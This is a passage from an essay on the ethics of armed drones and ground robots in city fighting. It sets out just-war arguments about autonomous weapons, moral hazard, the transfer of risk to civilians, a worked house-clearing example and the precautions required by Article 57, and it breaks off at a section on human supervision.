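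| Enter the flat armed and choose targets | Not reliably | It may kill residents, and no person chooses whom it shoots | Not on Strawser's argument |

### Should the argument stop at autonomous weapons?

Riesen thinks that anyone who accepts Strawser's case for drones should also accept autonomous weapons, if engineers can make them follow the laws of war as well, on average, as weapons under human control. He points out that soldiers risk not only death but also depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. He therefore widens Strawser's principle so that an army should avoid exposing its soldiers to needless lethal, psychological or moral risk. Moral risk here means the chance of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. A machine that selects its own targets would spare some soldiers the decision to kill.

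Olsthoorn notes that drone pilots may suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury like other military personnel, even though nobody can shoot back at them. But guilt differs from a bullet wound because the prospect of guilt may make a soldier more careful. Riesen replies that spreading the blame among designers and officials would not change how the machine behaves. That is true, but it might change how readily a commander releases the machine.

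Riesen himself raises the objection that autonomy saves few additional lives when the operator is already in a bunker thousands of miles away. This is a good objection for large drone aircraft, but a weaker one for ground robots, whose operators often have to stay within range of a radio link or cable. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, note that many Ukrainian drone pilots work so near the front that they are in almost constant danger. A robot that needed no link would let operators move further back.

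In a later paper, Strawser and his co-authors argued that autonomous weapons will always lack moral judgement, and that soldiers could therefore never trust them. Riesen answers that such a weapon does not need its own judgement. People would decide in advance what counts as a surrender or how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and engineers would test whether the machine could apply those decisions reliably. This is a fair way to frame the problem, but it makes the argument depend on test results, and DARPA never published the results for URSA. Rules written in advance may overlook a badly wounded man who cannot obey a drone's instructions. Until someone shows that a machine handles such cases as well as a person operating a robot remotely, it does not meet Riesen's own condition for using it.

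### Killing without sharing the risk

Some critics object to armed drones even when a person decides to fire. On one view of war, soldiers may kill each other because each threatens the other. In 2002 the legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that when one side can kill without any danger to itself, its soldiers can no longer claim self-defence. Yet every army tries to reach this position, and Kahn called this conflict "the paradox of riskless warfare". He thought that force without risk resembled police work, in which officers may harm only the guilty, whereas soldiers in war may attack enemies who have done nothing wrong.

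Strawser replies that someone fighting for a just cause has no duty to an unjust enemy to accept a minimum level of risk, because war is not a contest in which both sides deserve a fair chance. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) recounts that he sees drones as one more step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", after many weapons that most people already accept. The Soviet army was already driving tanks by radio in its war against Finland in 1939–40.

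Rebera and Wood also reject Kahn's strongest claims, relying on the work of another philosopher, Maciek Zając. In discussing whether remote killing is dishonourable, they point out that fleeing soldiers may be unable to shoot back. The law still allows an enemy to attack them unless they surrender, because they can regroup and fight later. Similarly, a sniper who cannot hit a robot's operator can still shoot the infantry in the next street or a resident trying to leave, and the operator is allowed to defend them.

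Hall takes the objection further in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, arguing that soldiers on opposing sides can only be equals if each has a life to lose. A drone has none, and its operator is half a world away, so Hall considers the killing closer to execution than to war. Hall adds that a country able to send drones against an enemy with only human fighters cannot be under serious threat from that enemy. That may be true of American strikes in Pakistan, but it does not hold in general, since a small country with a few hundred drones could still lose to a large army without any. Hall also accepts that the criticism would not apply if both sides had drones, as they do in Ukraine.

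City fighting is rarely riskless, even for an army that uses robots. If a robot goes through the door, the squad is still behind the wall outside, and someone in the house across the street may be aiming at the soldiers. The operator is also a lawful target. Kahn's objection would become more serious if an army captured a whole district from a distant command centre, with none of its own soldiers in danger. Even then, the defenders might be holding residents prisoner, and the attackers' safety would be a strange reason to forbid a rescue.

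Rebera and Wood draw a better conclusion from the loss of risk. They argue that people who fight in safety should meet higher standards than soldiers under fire, because they have more time and less to fear. The rules are the same for everyone, but a soldier in mortal danger has excuses that a remote operator lacks. The US Army's room-clearing drill, for example, lets soldiers treat a person within arm's reach as an immediate threat. That rule may make sense for a soldier who could die in the next second, but it makes no sense for someone operating an armed robot. An army that sends robots through doors should therefore rewrite the drill for them.

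Operators can meet a higher standard of restraint than soldiers at close range. In 2023 Ukrainian drones chased a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, up and down his trench until he came out with his hands raised and begged for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but held off, and their officers quickly agreed to take him prisoner. One pilot later said he had felt sorry for him. A soldier a few metres away might well have fired for fear of a grenade.

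Keeping soldiers out of danger can also hurt a military campaign if the people under attack despise the practice. Olsthoorn reports that people in parts of Pakistan saw American drones as cowardly, and that a Taliban commander claimed each strike brought him three or four suicide bombers. The commander had every reason to exaggerate, but Strawser concedes that an army should not use drones if studies showed that they made it harder to win over local people. The same ought to apply to robots in a city whose residents the army says it is protecting.

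### Can a person hand over the right to kill?

A different objection concerns who, or what, selects the target. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins begin with the idea that soldiers on both sides may attack each other without wronging each other. In their account, anyone who becomes a soldier gives up the right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return gains permission to target enemy soldiers.

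A civilian who murders a soldier still wrongs him, because the soldier has not given up this right to everybody. He gives it up only to those who can responsibly hold permission to target him, meaning those who understand the value of a human life and can decide not to shoot even when the rules allow it. In the view of Skerker and colleagues, a machine cannot do this, however well it imitates someone who can, because without a life or plans of its own it cannot understand what death means. The enemy soldier has therefore never given a machine permission to target him.

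A commander also cannot pass his own permission to kill on to an autonomous weapon. Skerker and colleagues compare this to a client who lets her accountant see her financial records, but has not agreed to let him send them to another firm to do the work. If this is right, an autonomous weapon wrongs the soldiers it kills even when it makes no mistakes and harms no civilians.

This objection does not apply to scout robots, because they don't target anyone, or to weapons that a person aims, at any distance. An operator who fires a robot's machine gun at a figure on the screen has chosen the target, though that is debatable if the operator fires merely because software has labelled the figure a threat.

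The line between aiming a weapon and delegating the choice of target is not always clear. Artillery crews often fire at a trench without knowing who is in it. A commander who sends an autonomous robot into a cellar that he knows contains only fighters may know more about its victims than the artillery crew does. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Purves and Jenkins argued that the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones was an illusion. In their later paper with Skerker, they try to find a difference that still holds when autonomous weapons are compared with long-range ones.

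Whether it succeeds depends partly on a much older dispute about whether soldiers on both sides of a war have equal rights to fight. Skerker and colleagues assume that they do, and do not defend this against its critics. In his reply about fair fights, Strawser assumes something closer to the opposite, that the justice of the cause affects what soldiers owe each other. A reader who agrees with him may doubt that an invader is entitled to object to being shot by a machine rather than a soldier.

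Skerker and colleagues also leave open whether their objection outweighs the lives that autonomous weapons might save. If a commander could capture a bunker with an autonomous weapon and lose nobody, sending infantry instead might mean ten deaths, even if the weapon would wrong the defenders. The objection is a reason to prefer a remotely operated weapon where one would work. It is harder to accept as grounds for an absolute ban, at least on a machine that could tell who was fighting and who had surrendered.

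### Do safer soldiers mean more wars?

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where an insured driver may take more risks because someone else will pay for the damage. A government may likewise be more willing to fight if machines take the place of its soldiers. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, writes that remote weapons attract democratic leaders whose citizens do not want to die, or lose their children, for aims they consider doubtful. In *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012), the peace researcher David Cortright worries that making force easy to use weakens the moral and political restraints on it, though he says he does not object to keeping soldiers safe.

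In *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier*, Sháněl (2026) applies the argument to ground robots. Coffins returning home remind the public that war kills their own soldiers, and a government that can promise fewer of them may find it easier to start or expand a war. Sháněl supports robots for supply, rescue and reconnaissance, but opposes letting them make decisions about killing. The distinction is sensible for other reasons, but it does not remove the moral hazard, because a robot that carries ammunition or brings back the wounded also reduces the number of coffins.

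*The Morality of Killing* (2012) quotes Strawser as accepting that drones might make it easier to go to war, but replying that any advantage in technology could do this. The post calls this reply close to sophistry. Riesen makes a similar reply for autonomous weapons and adds that the size of the effect is an empirical question. They are right that the problem is not unique to drones, but this does not make it harmless. A weapon that needs no soldiers in the country might change whether the fighting starts, whereas better helmets save some soldiers who are already fighting.

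Gross (2016) reports in *The New Way of War* that the United States carried out ten drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007, 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. Only about one strike in seven killed a militant leader. The United States probably would not have sent pilots or commandos into Pakistan 122 times in a year for such targets. The number of strikes then fell to 73, 48 and 27 in the next three years, even though the risk to drone crews had not risen. The low risk to crews made the campaign possible, but political decisions still determined its size.

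In 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that the American air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without its approval. One reason it gave was the low risk of American casualties. The campaign used crewed aircraft as well as drones, so the low risk was not due only to robots. But the case shows a government using the safety of its own forces to argue for less supervision.

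Residents might bear the harm from moral hazard, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an army makes ten raids a year and loses one soldier in each. Robots cut this to 0.2 soldiers a raid, and the army responds by making 30 raids. It now loses six soldiers a year instead of ten. If each raid also kills two residents, with or without robots, resident deaths rise from 20 to 60 a year. An army that looked only at its own losses could conclude that the robots had been a success.

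Greater willingness to fight is not always bad. After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993, fear of more losses helped keep the United States out of Rwanda the following year, when a genocide killed more than half a million people there. Machines might make it easier to stop the next genocide. The strength of this argument depends on how often governments fight for good reasons. Cortright thinks that just war standards, honestly applied, would rule out most of the wars that leaders call just.

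### What the experiments found

Experiments support part of the moral hazard argument. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz described two survey experiments in which Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depended heavily on context. People became much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect US forces, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were developing them. James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran a series of survey experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) and found that drones affected Americans' support for military action in ways that varied with the circumstances.

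These studies measured what the public said about imagined operations. A government also has to consider its allies, its budget and the chance of failure. Still, the Horowitz result gives reason to doubt that public opinion will hold back autonomous weapons, because protecting troops is the reason a government would be most likely to give for using them.

Once a crisis has begun, using machines may encourage restraint. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or an aircraft with people on board. Players tended to respond with more restraint to the loss of a drone, and a separate survey experiment supported the finding. The United States showed similar restraint in June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but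 called it off, and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been in the drone.

A government may be more willing to send a machine than a soldier somewhere dangerous, and may react more calmly if the machine is lost. These two effects could partly cancel out, although nobody knows how often. Losing a ground robot in a city leaves less room for restraint than losing a drone over the sea, because the squad that sent the robot may be only 50 metres away. If someone destroys the robot, the squad learns that an armed enemy is in the building and may respond with a tank.

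### Faster fights, longer wars

Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in *With AI, We'll See Faster Fights, but Longer Wars* (2019) that AI could speed up combat without bringing peace any sooner. Winning a firefight in ten minutes instead of an hour does little to settle the dispute that caused the war. And a government that loses few soldiers is under less pressure at home to stop fighting.

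The prediction that fights will be faster is uncertain, since the force with artificial intelligence in Squad X made decisions more slowly than its opponent. The prediction that wars will last longer is plausible but hard to test. The United States fought in Afghanistan for nearly 20 years, and relatively few Americans died there in the last few years of the war. But this was largely because Afghan soldiers had taken over most of the fighting and were dying in large numbers.

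The risk of moral hazard also depends on who is fighting. Ukraine did not choose to be invaded, and it would be perverse to tell Ukrainians to carry ammunition on their backs so that their government would feel more pressure to make peace. Moral hazard is a more serious worry when a powerful country is deciding whether to send forces to a distant city, because it can choose not to fight.

Even if robots make politicians more willing to start wars, that is a poor reason for a commander to send a soldier through a door ahead of a working robot. The war has already begun, and the soldier's death would be unlikely to persuade politicians to start fewer wars. Legislators can address the problem more directly, for example by requiring a vote on the use of force however few of the country's own soldiers are at risk.

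## Does the danger disappear, or does it fall on civilians?

A robot that enters a house first makes the soldiers behind it safer. Its effect on the residents' safety depends on how the soldiers respond to what it finds. They can hold their fire if the camera shows a family, but if it shows two gunmen, they may call in a tank shell that kills a family the robot missed. Armies have often protected their own troops in ways that endangered civilians, and philosophers disagree about how much of this is acceptable. Robots remove part of the disagreement because a machine can take some of the risks that would otherwise fall on a soldier or a resident.

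### Wars that moved the danger

Force protection means the measures an army takes to keep its own soldiers alive. Many of these, such as body armour, harm nobody. Others lower the danger to soldiers by raising it for someone else, usually civilians, which is called risk transfer. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO aircraft bombed from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire. The legal philosopher David Luban, in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), writes that this reportedly made the bombing less precise and killed more civilians than low-altitude bombing would have. NATO lost nobody in combat. Luban puts the civilian dead at more than a thousand, though Human Rights Watch counted about 500.

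The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this pattern "risk-transfer war". In *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*, he accepts that recent Western wars come closer to the standards of a just war than earlier ones in which armies systematically attacked civilians. But he also describes a "militarism of small massacres", in which strikes repeatedly kill civilians in small groups. His later article *The Legitimacy of War Today*, published by E-International Relations, applies the idea of risk transfer to the 1991 Gulf War. The bombing may have directly caused as few as 3,000 civilian casualties, but perhaps 100,000 or more people died later, either from disease after the United States destroyed infrastructure or when the Iraqi government put down revolts. The idea fits the deaths from disease better than the deaths in the revolts, since Iraqi forces carried out the repression.

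In Afghanistan the danger shifted from civilians to soldiers and then back to civilians. NATO began to rely less on air support in 2009, and Bohrer and Osiel report in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* that fewer Afghan civilians died but more Western soldiers did. These losses increased the pressure at home to withdraw, and commanders turned back to air power. From mid-2010 coalition aircraft flew about 50 per cent more attack sorties than in the same period of 2009, and civilian casualties rose again. The United States was also sending many more troops at the time, so the change of tactics probably does not explain all the extra soldiers' deaths.

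In Mosul, Iraqi units asked for more fire support as they lost men. The philosopher Maciek Zając argues in *Preventing Another Mosul* that this shifted much of the risk to residents. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the Western allies alone used about 29,000 munitions in the city.

### How much risk must a soldier accept?

In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin published an ethical doctrine for fighting terrorists. As Bohrer and Osiel summarise it, a state should first protect its own civilians and any others under its effective control, then its soldiers, and only then foreign civilians outside its control. Kasher gives the example of a building that holds both terrorists and their neighbours. The army can bomb it and kill many of the neighbours, or send in soldiers, who would kill fewer but might die themselves. If the state does not control the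 area, Kasher thinks it should bomb, because the terrorists, not the state, put the neighbours in danger. A soldier ordered inside could fairly ask why his own state put an enemy citizen's safety before his.

The Israeli military never officially adopted the doctrine. Kasher and Yadlin write in *Determining Norms for Warfare in New Situations*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, that three chiefs of staff nonetheless expressed support for its principles.

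Two other philosophers, Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, in *Israel* (2009), rejected this order of priorities. Rocker (2009), in *Bombing civilians*, quotes their alternative, which is that soldiers should take as much care around enemy civilians as they would around their own. They defend it with four versions of one story, in which Hezbollah fighters capture the Israeli kibbutz of Manara and the army has to retake it:

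1. The fighters are holding the Israelis who live there.
2. They are holding American Jews who came to support Israel.
3. They are holding Americans who came to protest against Israeli policy.
4. The Israelis have escaped, and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields.

Margalit and Walzer compare four versions of a case in which only the captives' nationality or opinions change. Most people would expect the soldiers to take some risk to avoid killing the captives when they are Israelis. Since neither nationality nor opinions make anyone a fighter, Margalit and Walzer conclude that the soldiers must accept the same risk in all four versions.

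Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that Israel has effective control of a kibbutz on its own territory, so the stricter standards of police work would apply there. Margalit and Walzer answered that if the army controlled the place, it would not have to fight its way in. Their answer is convincing and leaves Kasher and Yadlin without a good reason to treat the Lebanese villagers differently from the Americans.

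The kibbutz example shows that soldiers owe all civilians equal care, but not how much. Margalit and Walzer exempt soldiers only from suicidal risks and risks that would make the mission impossibly difficult. McMahan notes that even people who hold the traditional view, that soldiers must accept some extra risk to spare civilians, disagree about how much risk that is. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* finds some value in treating all civilians as if they were one's own, but argues that this is not enough and can mislead. One difficulty is that an army that takes little care of its own civilians could apply the rule and take just as little care of others. Mosul's residents were Iraqi citizens, and the Iraqi army still shelled their neighbourhoods.

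The two sides argued again in 2016. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) pointed out that soldiers face mines, tunnels and deliberate enemy fire, while many civilians can leave after a warning or shelter at home. They denied wanting soldiers to face no risk, but considered any risk beyond what the mission needed excessive in most such cases. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, replied that this meant soldiers should accept no additional risk. Yet Kasher and Yadlin also accept proportionality, which will sometimes forbid the attack that is safest for the soldiers. If bombing a building would kill too many neighbours, the army has to send soldiers closer or give up the attack. Unless Kasher and Yadlin would always have the army give up the attack, they too must accept some additional risk.

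Walzer also answered the soldier's question, saying that a government owes its soldiers reasons for the risks it orders them to take, and that avoiding the deaths of innocent people is one of those reasons.

### Comparing the two risks

Luban compares the danger to soldiers with the danger to civilians using what he calls the risk transfer ratio, which is the extra risk to civilians divided by the risk that soldiers avoid. Suppose an army can fight house by house or shell from a distance, and shelling would save one soldier but kill three more civilians. The ratio is then 3. Luban argues that it should never exceed 1, because a soldier's life is worth as much as a civilian's but no more. He also thinks that professional honour may require soldiers to accept a larger risk to spare civilians a smaller one, as firefighters do.

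His main reason is that the soldiers' own weapons create the danger. Someone whose blasting work goes wrong should not run away and leave bystanders to deal with it. This duty applies whatever the bystanders' nationality, just as a driver abroad must still take care around foreign pedestrians. Soldiers may still take heroic risks for their own people that they would not take for others, as long as everyone gets the minimum protection.

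Luban tests the ratio on a case from Walzer. In the First World War, a British soldier named Frank Richards was ordered to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. He shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out. Luban supposes that if Germans are in the cellar, the warning gives Richards a 50 per cent chance of death or injury. Without a warning he is safe, but any civilians inside will certainly be killed or hurt. The ratio looks like 100 to 50, or 2 to 1.

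But if only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, Richards's average risk from shouting is only 5 per cent, and Luban puts the ratio at 20 to 1. He averages only the soldier's risk across the cellars. Averaging the civilians' risk too, since they are in nine cellars out of ten, gives a ratio of 90 to 5, or 18 to 1, which hardly affects his point. If nine cellars in ten held Germans, however, Richards would be taking a 45 per cent risk to spare civilians an average risk of 10 per cent, a ratio of about 0.2 to 1. What Richards should do therefore depends heavily on who is usually in the cellars, and also on the size of his own risk. Luban thinks 50 per cent would be too much to ask of any soldier, but 5 per cent might not be.

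Three US Army majors who had fought in Iraq told Luban that soldiers should accept some risk to spare civilians. They were trained in philosophy and taught ethics, so they may not be typical.

Bohrer and Osiel object that soldiers are often in more danger than civilians, because the enemy is trying to kill them and may pursue them if they run. This weakens Luban's claim that soldiers in close fighting are much safer than residents. It weakens the ratio less, because the ratio compares how much each group's risk changes when the army switches tactics. Soldiers could face most of the danger in a house and still be wrong to shell it, if shelling saved one soldier and killed four residents.

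Rescues raise a stronger objection to a strict limit of one civilian per soldier. If a captured soldier is in a house with an elderly couple who will probably die in the crossfire, the limit could forbid her comrades to save her. Bohrer and Osiel also ask whether an army may stop the assassination of its chief of staff if this means killing two civilians. They think it may, because a soldier has value both as a human being and as a military asset. Luban calls this double counting. The example is persuasive for a general whose death might change the course of a war, but it has little bearing on an ordinary squad, whose members are seldom so hard to replace.

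### What changes when a robot goes first

Because the robot is exposed instead of a soldier, its operator can wait to see whether the object in someone's hand is a phone or a pistol. Force protection therefore no longer justifies an early shot, unless the person is threatening soldiers or residents nearby.

On Bohrer and Osiel's account, a robot has value only as a military asset. Saving it can count as a military advantage, but usually a small one. A commander could not justify killing a family to save a damaged scout robot. The decision would be harder if the robot were carrying ammunition to a surrounded squad, but then the soldiers' lives would be the reason to protect it.

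A robot could also have helped Richards. He could have sent it to the cellar door to call out the warning, then watched who came up the steps. This would have removed nearly all the risk that made the warning brave.

In their exchange with Margalit and Walzer in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin agreed that an army should accept costs to reduce harm to civilians, but said that a "cost" need not put soldiers in "jeopardy". They gave the example of more than 150,000 telephone calls warning people in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people always stay behind because they are old or ill, are caring for someone, fear looters or have nowhere to go. They said an army therefore has to try to find out whether civilians have left, and thought this would probably put soldiers at risk. A robot can do some of this work, and losing one is a cost that puts no soldier in jeopardy.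 Kasher and Yadlin should therefore welcome this use of robots, which leaves the two sides little to disagree about on this point.

Sending in a robot first may still be a military disadvantage. Kasher and Yadlin warn that trying to separate terrorists from their neighbours before an attack gives away surprise and reveals where the soldiers are. A robot climbing the stairs would do the same, and the gunmen might use the time before the attack to move a family into the room with them.

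The disagreement returns if the robot finds gunmen and a family in the same house. Kasher and Yadlin's priorities would favour shelling it from a safe distance, provided the expected deaths were not disproportionate. Margalit and Walzer would usually want soldiers to get closer. Strawser's principle against needless risk does not settle this, because it permits only just means, and the two sides disagree about whether shelling would be just.

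Soldiers may also use heavier fire because of what a robot shows them. Without the robot, they might have avoided a house or entered it carefully. Once they have seen two gunmen inside on a screen, they have a target and an exact location, and they can be tempted to treat an empty-looking back room as proof that nobody else is there.

### The case that robots can save a city

Jenna Allen and Deane-Peter Baker argue that robots could make city fighting less destructive. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Can the Robots Save the City?* summarises their argument that autonomous weapons might replace some artillery and bombing, because the weapons could move in and around buildings without destroying them while their operators stayed at a safe distance. This could reduce the danger to both soldiers and residents.

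Baker and David Kilcullen, his colleague at the University of New South Wales, led an experiment on this question using a matrix wargame, in which players describe their intended actions and argue about the likely results. In scenarios set in 2035, an Australian force fought a capable enemy that had lethal autonomous weapons. The researchers varied the Australians' equipment and their rules on using force. Stricter rules, meant to reflect possible future limits on fighting in crowded cities, changed how the players planned to use artillery and other indirect fire. Robots gave them other ways to get some of the same results.

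The matrix game is useful evidence that planners with robots might choose to shell less, but it is weak evidence about how many residents would survive, because its results depend on the players' judgement of what the robots could do. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the game mainly as a way to teach the ethical issues. The researchers followed it with live experiments and accepted that no single set of experiments could be conclusive.

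One result suggests that some of the danger would shift again. The enemy placed a higher value on targets with people in them, and the researchers expected this preference to grow as robots became common. Defenders might ignore the robot in the street and look for its operator. If the operator were working from an occupied block of flats nearby, its residents could be in more danger than before.

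Zając makes a bolder version of the argument in *Preventing Another Mosul*. He considers a city whose defenders will not let residents leave and do not care how many die. The attackers can use heavy fire and kill many residents, use lighter weapons and lose many soldiers, or leave the residents under the defenders' rule. He doubts that more precise bombing could help enough, because even a very careful army would often bury families trapped near the fighting. He prefers sending robots through the doors first, so that the attackers can use lighter weapons and lose fewer soldiers. He thinks this may be a moral duty, even if some robots have to select targets by themselves.

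Zając also rejects the excuse that the defenders are to blame for every death. Hostage-takers bear the main responsibility for what happens during a rescue, but police still must not shoot hostages carelessly or transfer all the danger to them. The same applies when the hostages are a city's population.

Zając's comparison with a bomb is harder to accept. He argues that even a robot that could not tell civilians from fighters would be no less discriminating than a 500-pound bomb. It might kill everyone in a building, but the building would still stand. The comparison is fair if the army would otherwise drop the bomb. But commanders might send a cheap robot with a machine gun into many houses they would never have bombed, which could increase the total number of deaths.

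Armies can also use robots to deliver heavy explosives, as Ukraine and Israel have done. These robots kept soldiers at a distance but did not replace explosives with less destructive weapons. Allen and Baker's argument holds only if commanders use robots in place of heavy fire, not to deliver it.

### One house, five ways to take it

The effect of using a robot depends heavily on what it replaces, as an invented example shows. A squad has to take a house that has a 30 per cent chance of holding fighters and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of holding four civilians. Shelling the house kills everyone inside. If soldiers enter instead and find fighters, 0.5 soldiers die on average, and one civilian also dies if civilians are present.

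Shelling the house without looking kills no soldiers and an average of 2 civilians, because four civilians are there half the time. Entering without a robot kills an average of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 soldiers. Fighters and civilians are both present 15 per cent of the time, so entering also kills an average of 0.15 civilians.

Now suppose the squad has a robot that always finds fighters but misses the civilians in 10 per cent of the houses that hold them. Soldiers who enter after seeing its report suffer and cause half the usual losses. The squad could follow a cautious rule and shell only if the robot sees fighters and no civilians. Otherwise it enters. The dangerous case is the 15 per cent of houses that hold both groups:

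- In a tenth of these, the robot misses the civilians and the squad shells. This adds 0.15 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.06 civilian deaths.
- In the other nine-tenths, soldiers enter with a warning. This adds 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0675 civilian deaths and 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.25 = about 0.03 deaths among soldiers.

The total is about 0.03 soldiers and 0.13 civilians, so the robot makes both groups safer than if soldiers had entered without it. If the squad instead shelled whenever the robot saw fighters, no soldiers would die, but 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 civilians would die on average. If the squad never shelled and always entered after seeing the robot's report, soldier and civilian deaths would both be half of what they are when soldiers enter without the robot.

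| Method | Soldiers killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Shell without looking | 0 | 2.00 |
| Enter without a robot | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Send the robot, shell only if it sees fighters and no civilians, otherwise enter | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Send the robot, shell whenever it sees fighters | 0 | 0.60 |
| Send the robot, then always enter | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Shelling whenever the robot sees fighters kills 0.6 residents on average, compared with 2 for shelling blindly, but it is four times as deadly for residents as sending soldiers in without a robot. Allen and Baker's case is therefore strong when an army would otherwise destroy the house, but an army that would otherwise have sent infantry could kill more civilians by using the same robot.

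Whether the cautious rule protects civilians also depends on how often the robot misses them. If it misses civilians in a share *m* of the houses that hold them, civilian deaths under the rule are 0.15 × (4*m* + 0.5 × (1 − *m*)). This equals the 0.15 deaths from plain entry when *m* is one-seventh (about 14 per cent). Above that, residents would be safer if the squad had no robot and went straight in. At 20 per cent, deaths under the rule rise to 0.18.

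Fourteen per cent is a demanding standard. Even the best teams in the Subterranean Challenge missed about 43 per cent of the objects. If a robot missed families that often, about 0.3 civilians would die under the cautious rule, twice as many as under plain entry. Robots have improved since 2021, and four people in a house should be easier to find than one mobile phone in a cave. But the residents may be hiding in a cellar, or the fighters may have locked them in a room the robot cannot enter.

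Even if the robot misses the civilians in only 10 per cent of the houses that have them, there is a real chance that a family is inside a house reported as "fighters, no civilians". In the example, 50 of every 100 houses have no civilians, and the robot misses the civilians in another 5. A family is therefore present in 5 of the 55 houses that appear to have no civilians, or about 9 per cent. If 80 per cent of the houses had families in them, the figure would be about 29 per cent.

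Compared with the cautious rule, shelling whenever the robot sees fighters saves about 0.034 soldiers and kills about 0.47 more civilians. That is about 14 more civilians killed for each soldier saved, far over Luban's limit. The cautious rule is also slightly over the limit. Compared with always entering, it saves 0.041 soldiers and kills 0.053 more civilians, or about 1.3 for each soldier saved. It would meet the limit only if the robot missed fewer than about 8 per cent of families. An army that kept to Luban's limit would therefore still send soldiers into some houses where the robot had seen only gunmen.

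The example probably overstates the robot's benefit, because it assumes that the robot's report halves the losses when soldiers enter but ignores that the robot's arrival also alerts the defenders. If this warning cancelled out the benefit of the report, an average of 0.195 civilians would die under the cautious rule, more than with plain entry, although the rule would still reduce soldiers' deaths.

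The assumption that fighters and families share houses only by chance is also doubtful, because Islamic State deliberately kept them together in Mosul. If 90 per cent of the houses with fighters also held four civilians, shelling whenever the robot saw fighters would kill 1.08 civilians per house instead of 0.6. The break-even miss rate would still be 14 per cent, because it does not depend on how often fighters and civilians are together. But fighters who wanted the squad to kill civilians could raise the miss rate by hiding civilians from the robot.

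### Does owning a robot change what the law requires?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions attackers must take. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm will be excessive. They must give a warning where circumstances permit. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but Luban considers its rule on proportionality binding on all states as customary law.

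The word "feasible" is hard to interpret. During the negotiations, some delegations took it to mean whatever was practically possible in the circumstances, including circumstances relevant to the success of military operations. The Red Cross commentary on the treaty calls the reference to military success too broad, because an army could use it as a reason to neglect civilians. Luban thinks it would be wrong to call a precaution feasible just because the technology exists, or infeasible just because it slightly increases the danger to soldiers. The treaty leaves a wide range of interpretations open between these extremes, probably because the states could not agree.

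Bohrer and Osiel quote a British military manual, which states that proportionality "does not itself require the attacker to accept increased risk". But taking precautions is a separate duty, so an attack that would cause proportionate harm may still be unlawful if the attackers could feasibly have caused less.

A robot makes much of this dispute unnecessary. If a squad has a working robot beside it and time to use it, sending the robot to look puts hardly anyone in more danger, so even a lawyer who thinks soldiers need not accept extra risk should usually call this precaution feasible. The same goes for giving a warning through the robot's loudspeaker. In this sense, owning robots widens what the law requires, because an excuse that was reasonable for Richards may not be for a squad with a robot.

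But the robot has to be usable at that moment. A squad may have one robot and ten houses to check, or no radio signal past the first floor. Soldiers in the open who are being fired on from a house may not be able to wait 20 minutes for a robot to search it. Planners have less excuse for not using robots than soldiers under fire do. A commander who spends a month preparing to take a district but leaves the robots in a depot cannot very convincingly claim on the day that using them is infeasible.

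The attackers' duty also includes acting on what the robot shows and allowing for what it may have missed. An operator who sees a child on the screen can no longer claim not to have known. In the invented house, if the robot reports fighters and no civilians, shelling would still cause an expected 0.36 civilian deaths. A commander who knows the robot's error rate should include these deaths when deciding whether the attack is proportionate.

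A government's wish to avoid military funerals does not justify greater harm to civilians. Luban accepts that protecting soldiers is a military advantage, but not that low casualties should count for more because the public would otherwise turn against the war. If they did, an army whose public was less willing to accept losses would be allowed to kill more foreign civilians. By the same reasoning, a government's promise to voters of a robot assault without casualties does not entitle its commanders to shell a house that soldiers could enter.

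Article 57 does not explicitly require states to buy robots. An army with many of them may therefore have to take precautions that a poorer army fighting in the next street does not. Residents' protection would then depend partly on the attacker's budget, but the alternative would be to demand precautions that the poorer army cannot take. A state could avoid the stricter duty by buying no robots, but few are likely to, since armies want them mainly to protect their own soldiers.

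## Can soldiers supervise the machines they fight beside?

One soldier can usually supervise one unarmed robot while it searches a house, if the radio works and someone else is watching the street. Supervising several robots is much harder, especially if they carry weapons. In trials, one person has directed about 100 robots at once, but was often overloaded even though nobody was shooting. People who are busy or frightened also tend to accept what a machine reports, so requiring human approval may protect residents less than it seems to. Governments generally agree that people should keep control over the use of force, but disagree about what that means. In November 2026, a United Nations conference failed to start negotiations on binding rules.

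### What a supervisor needs

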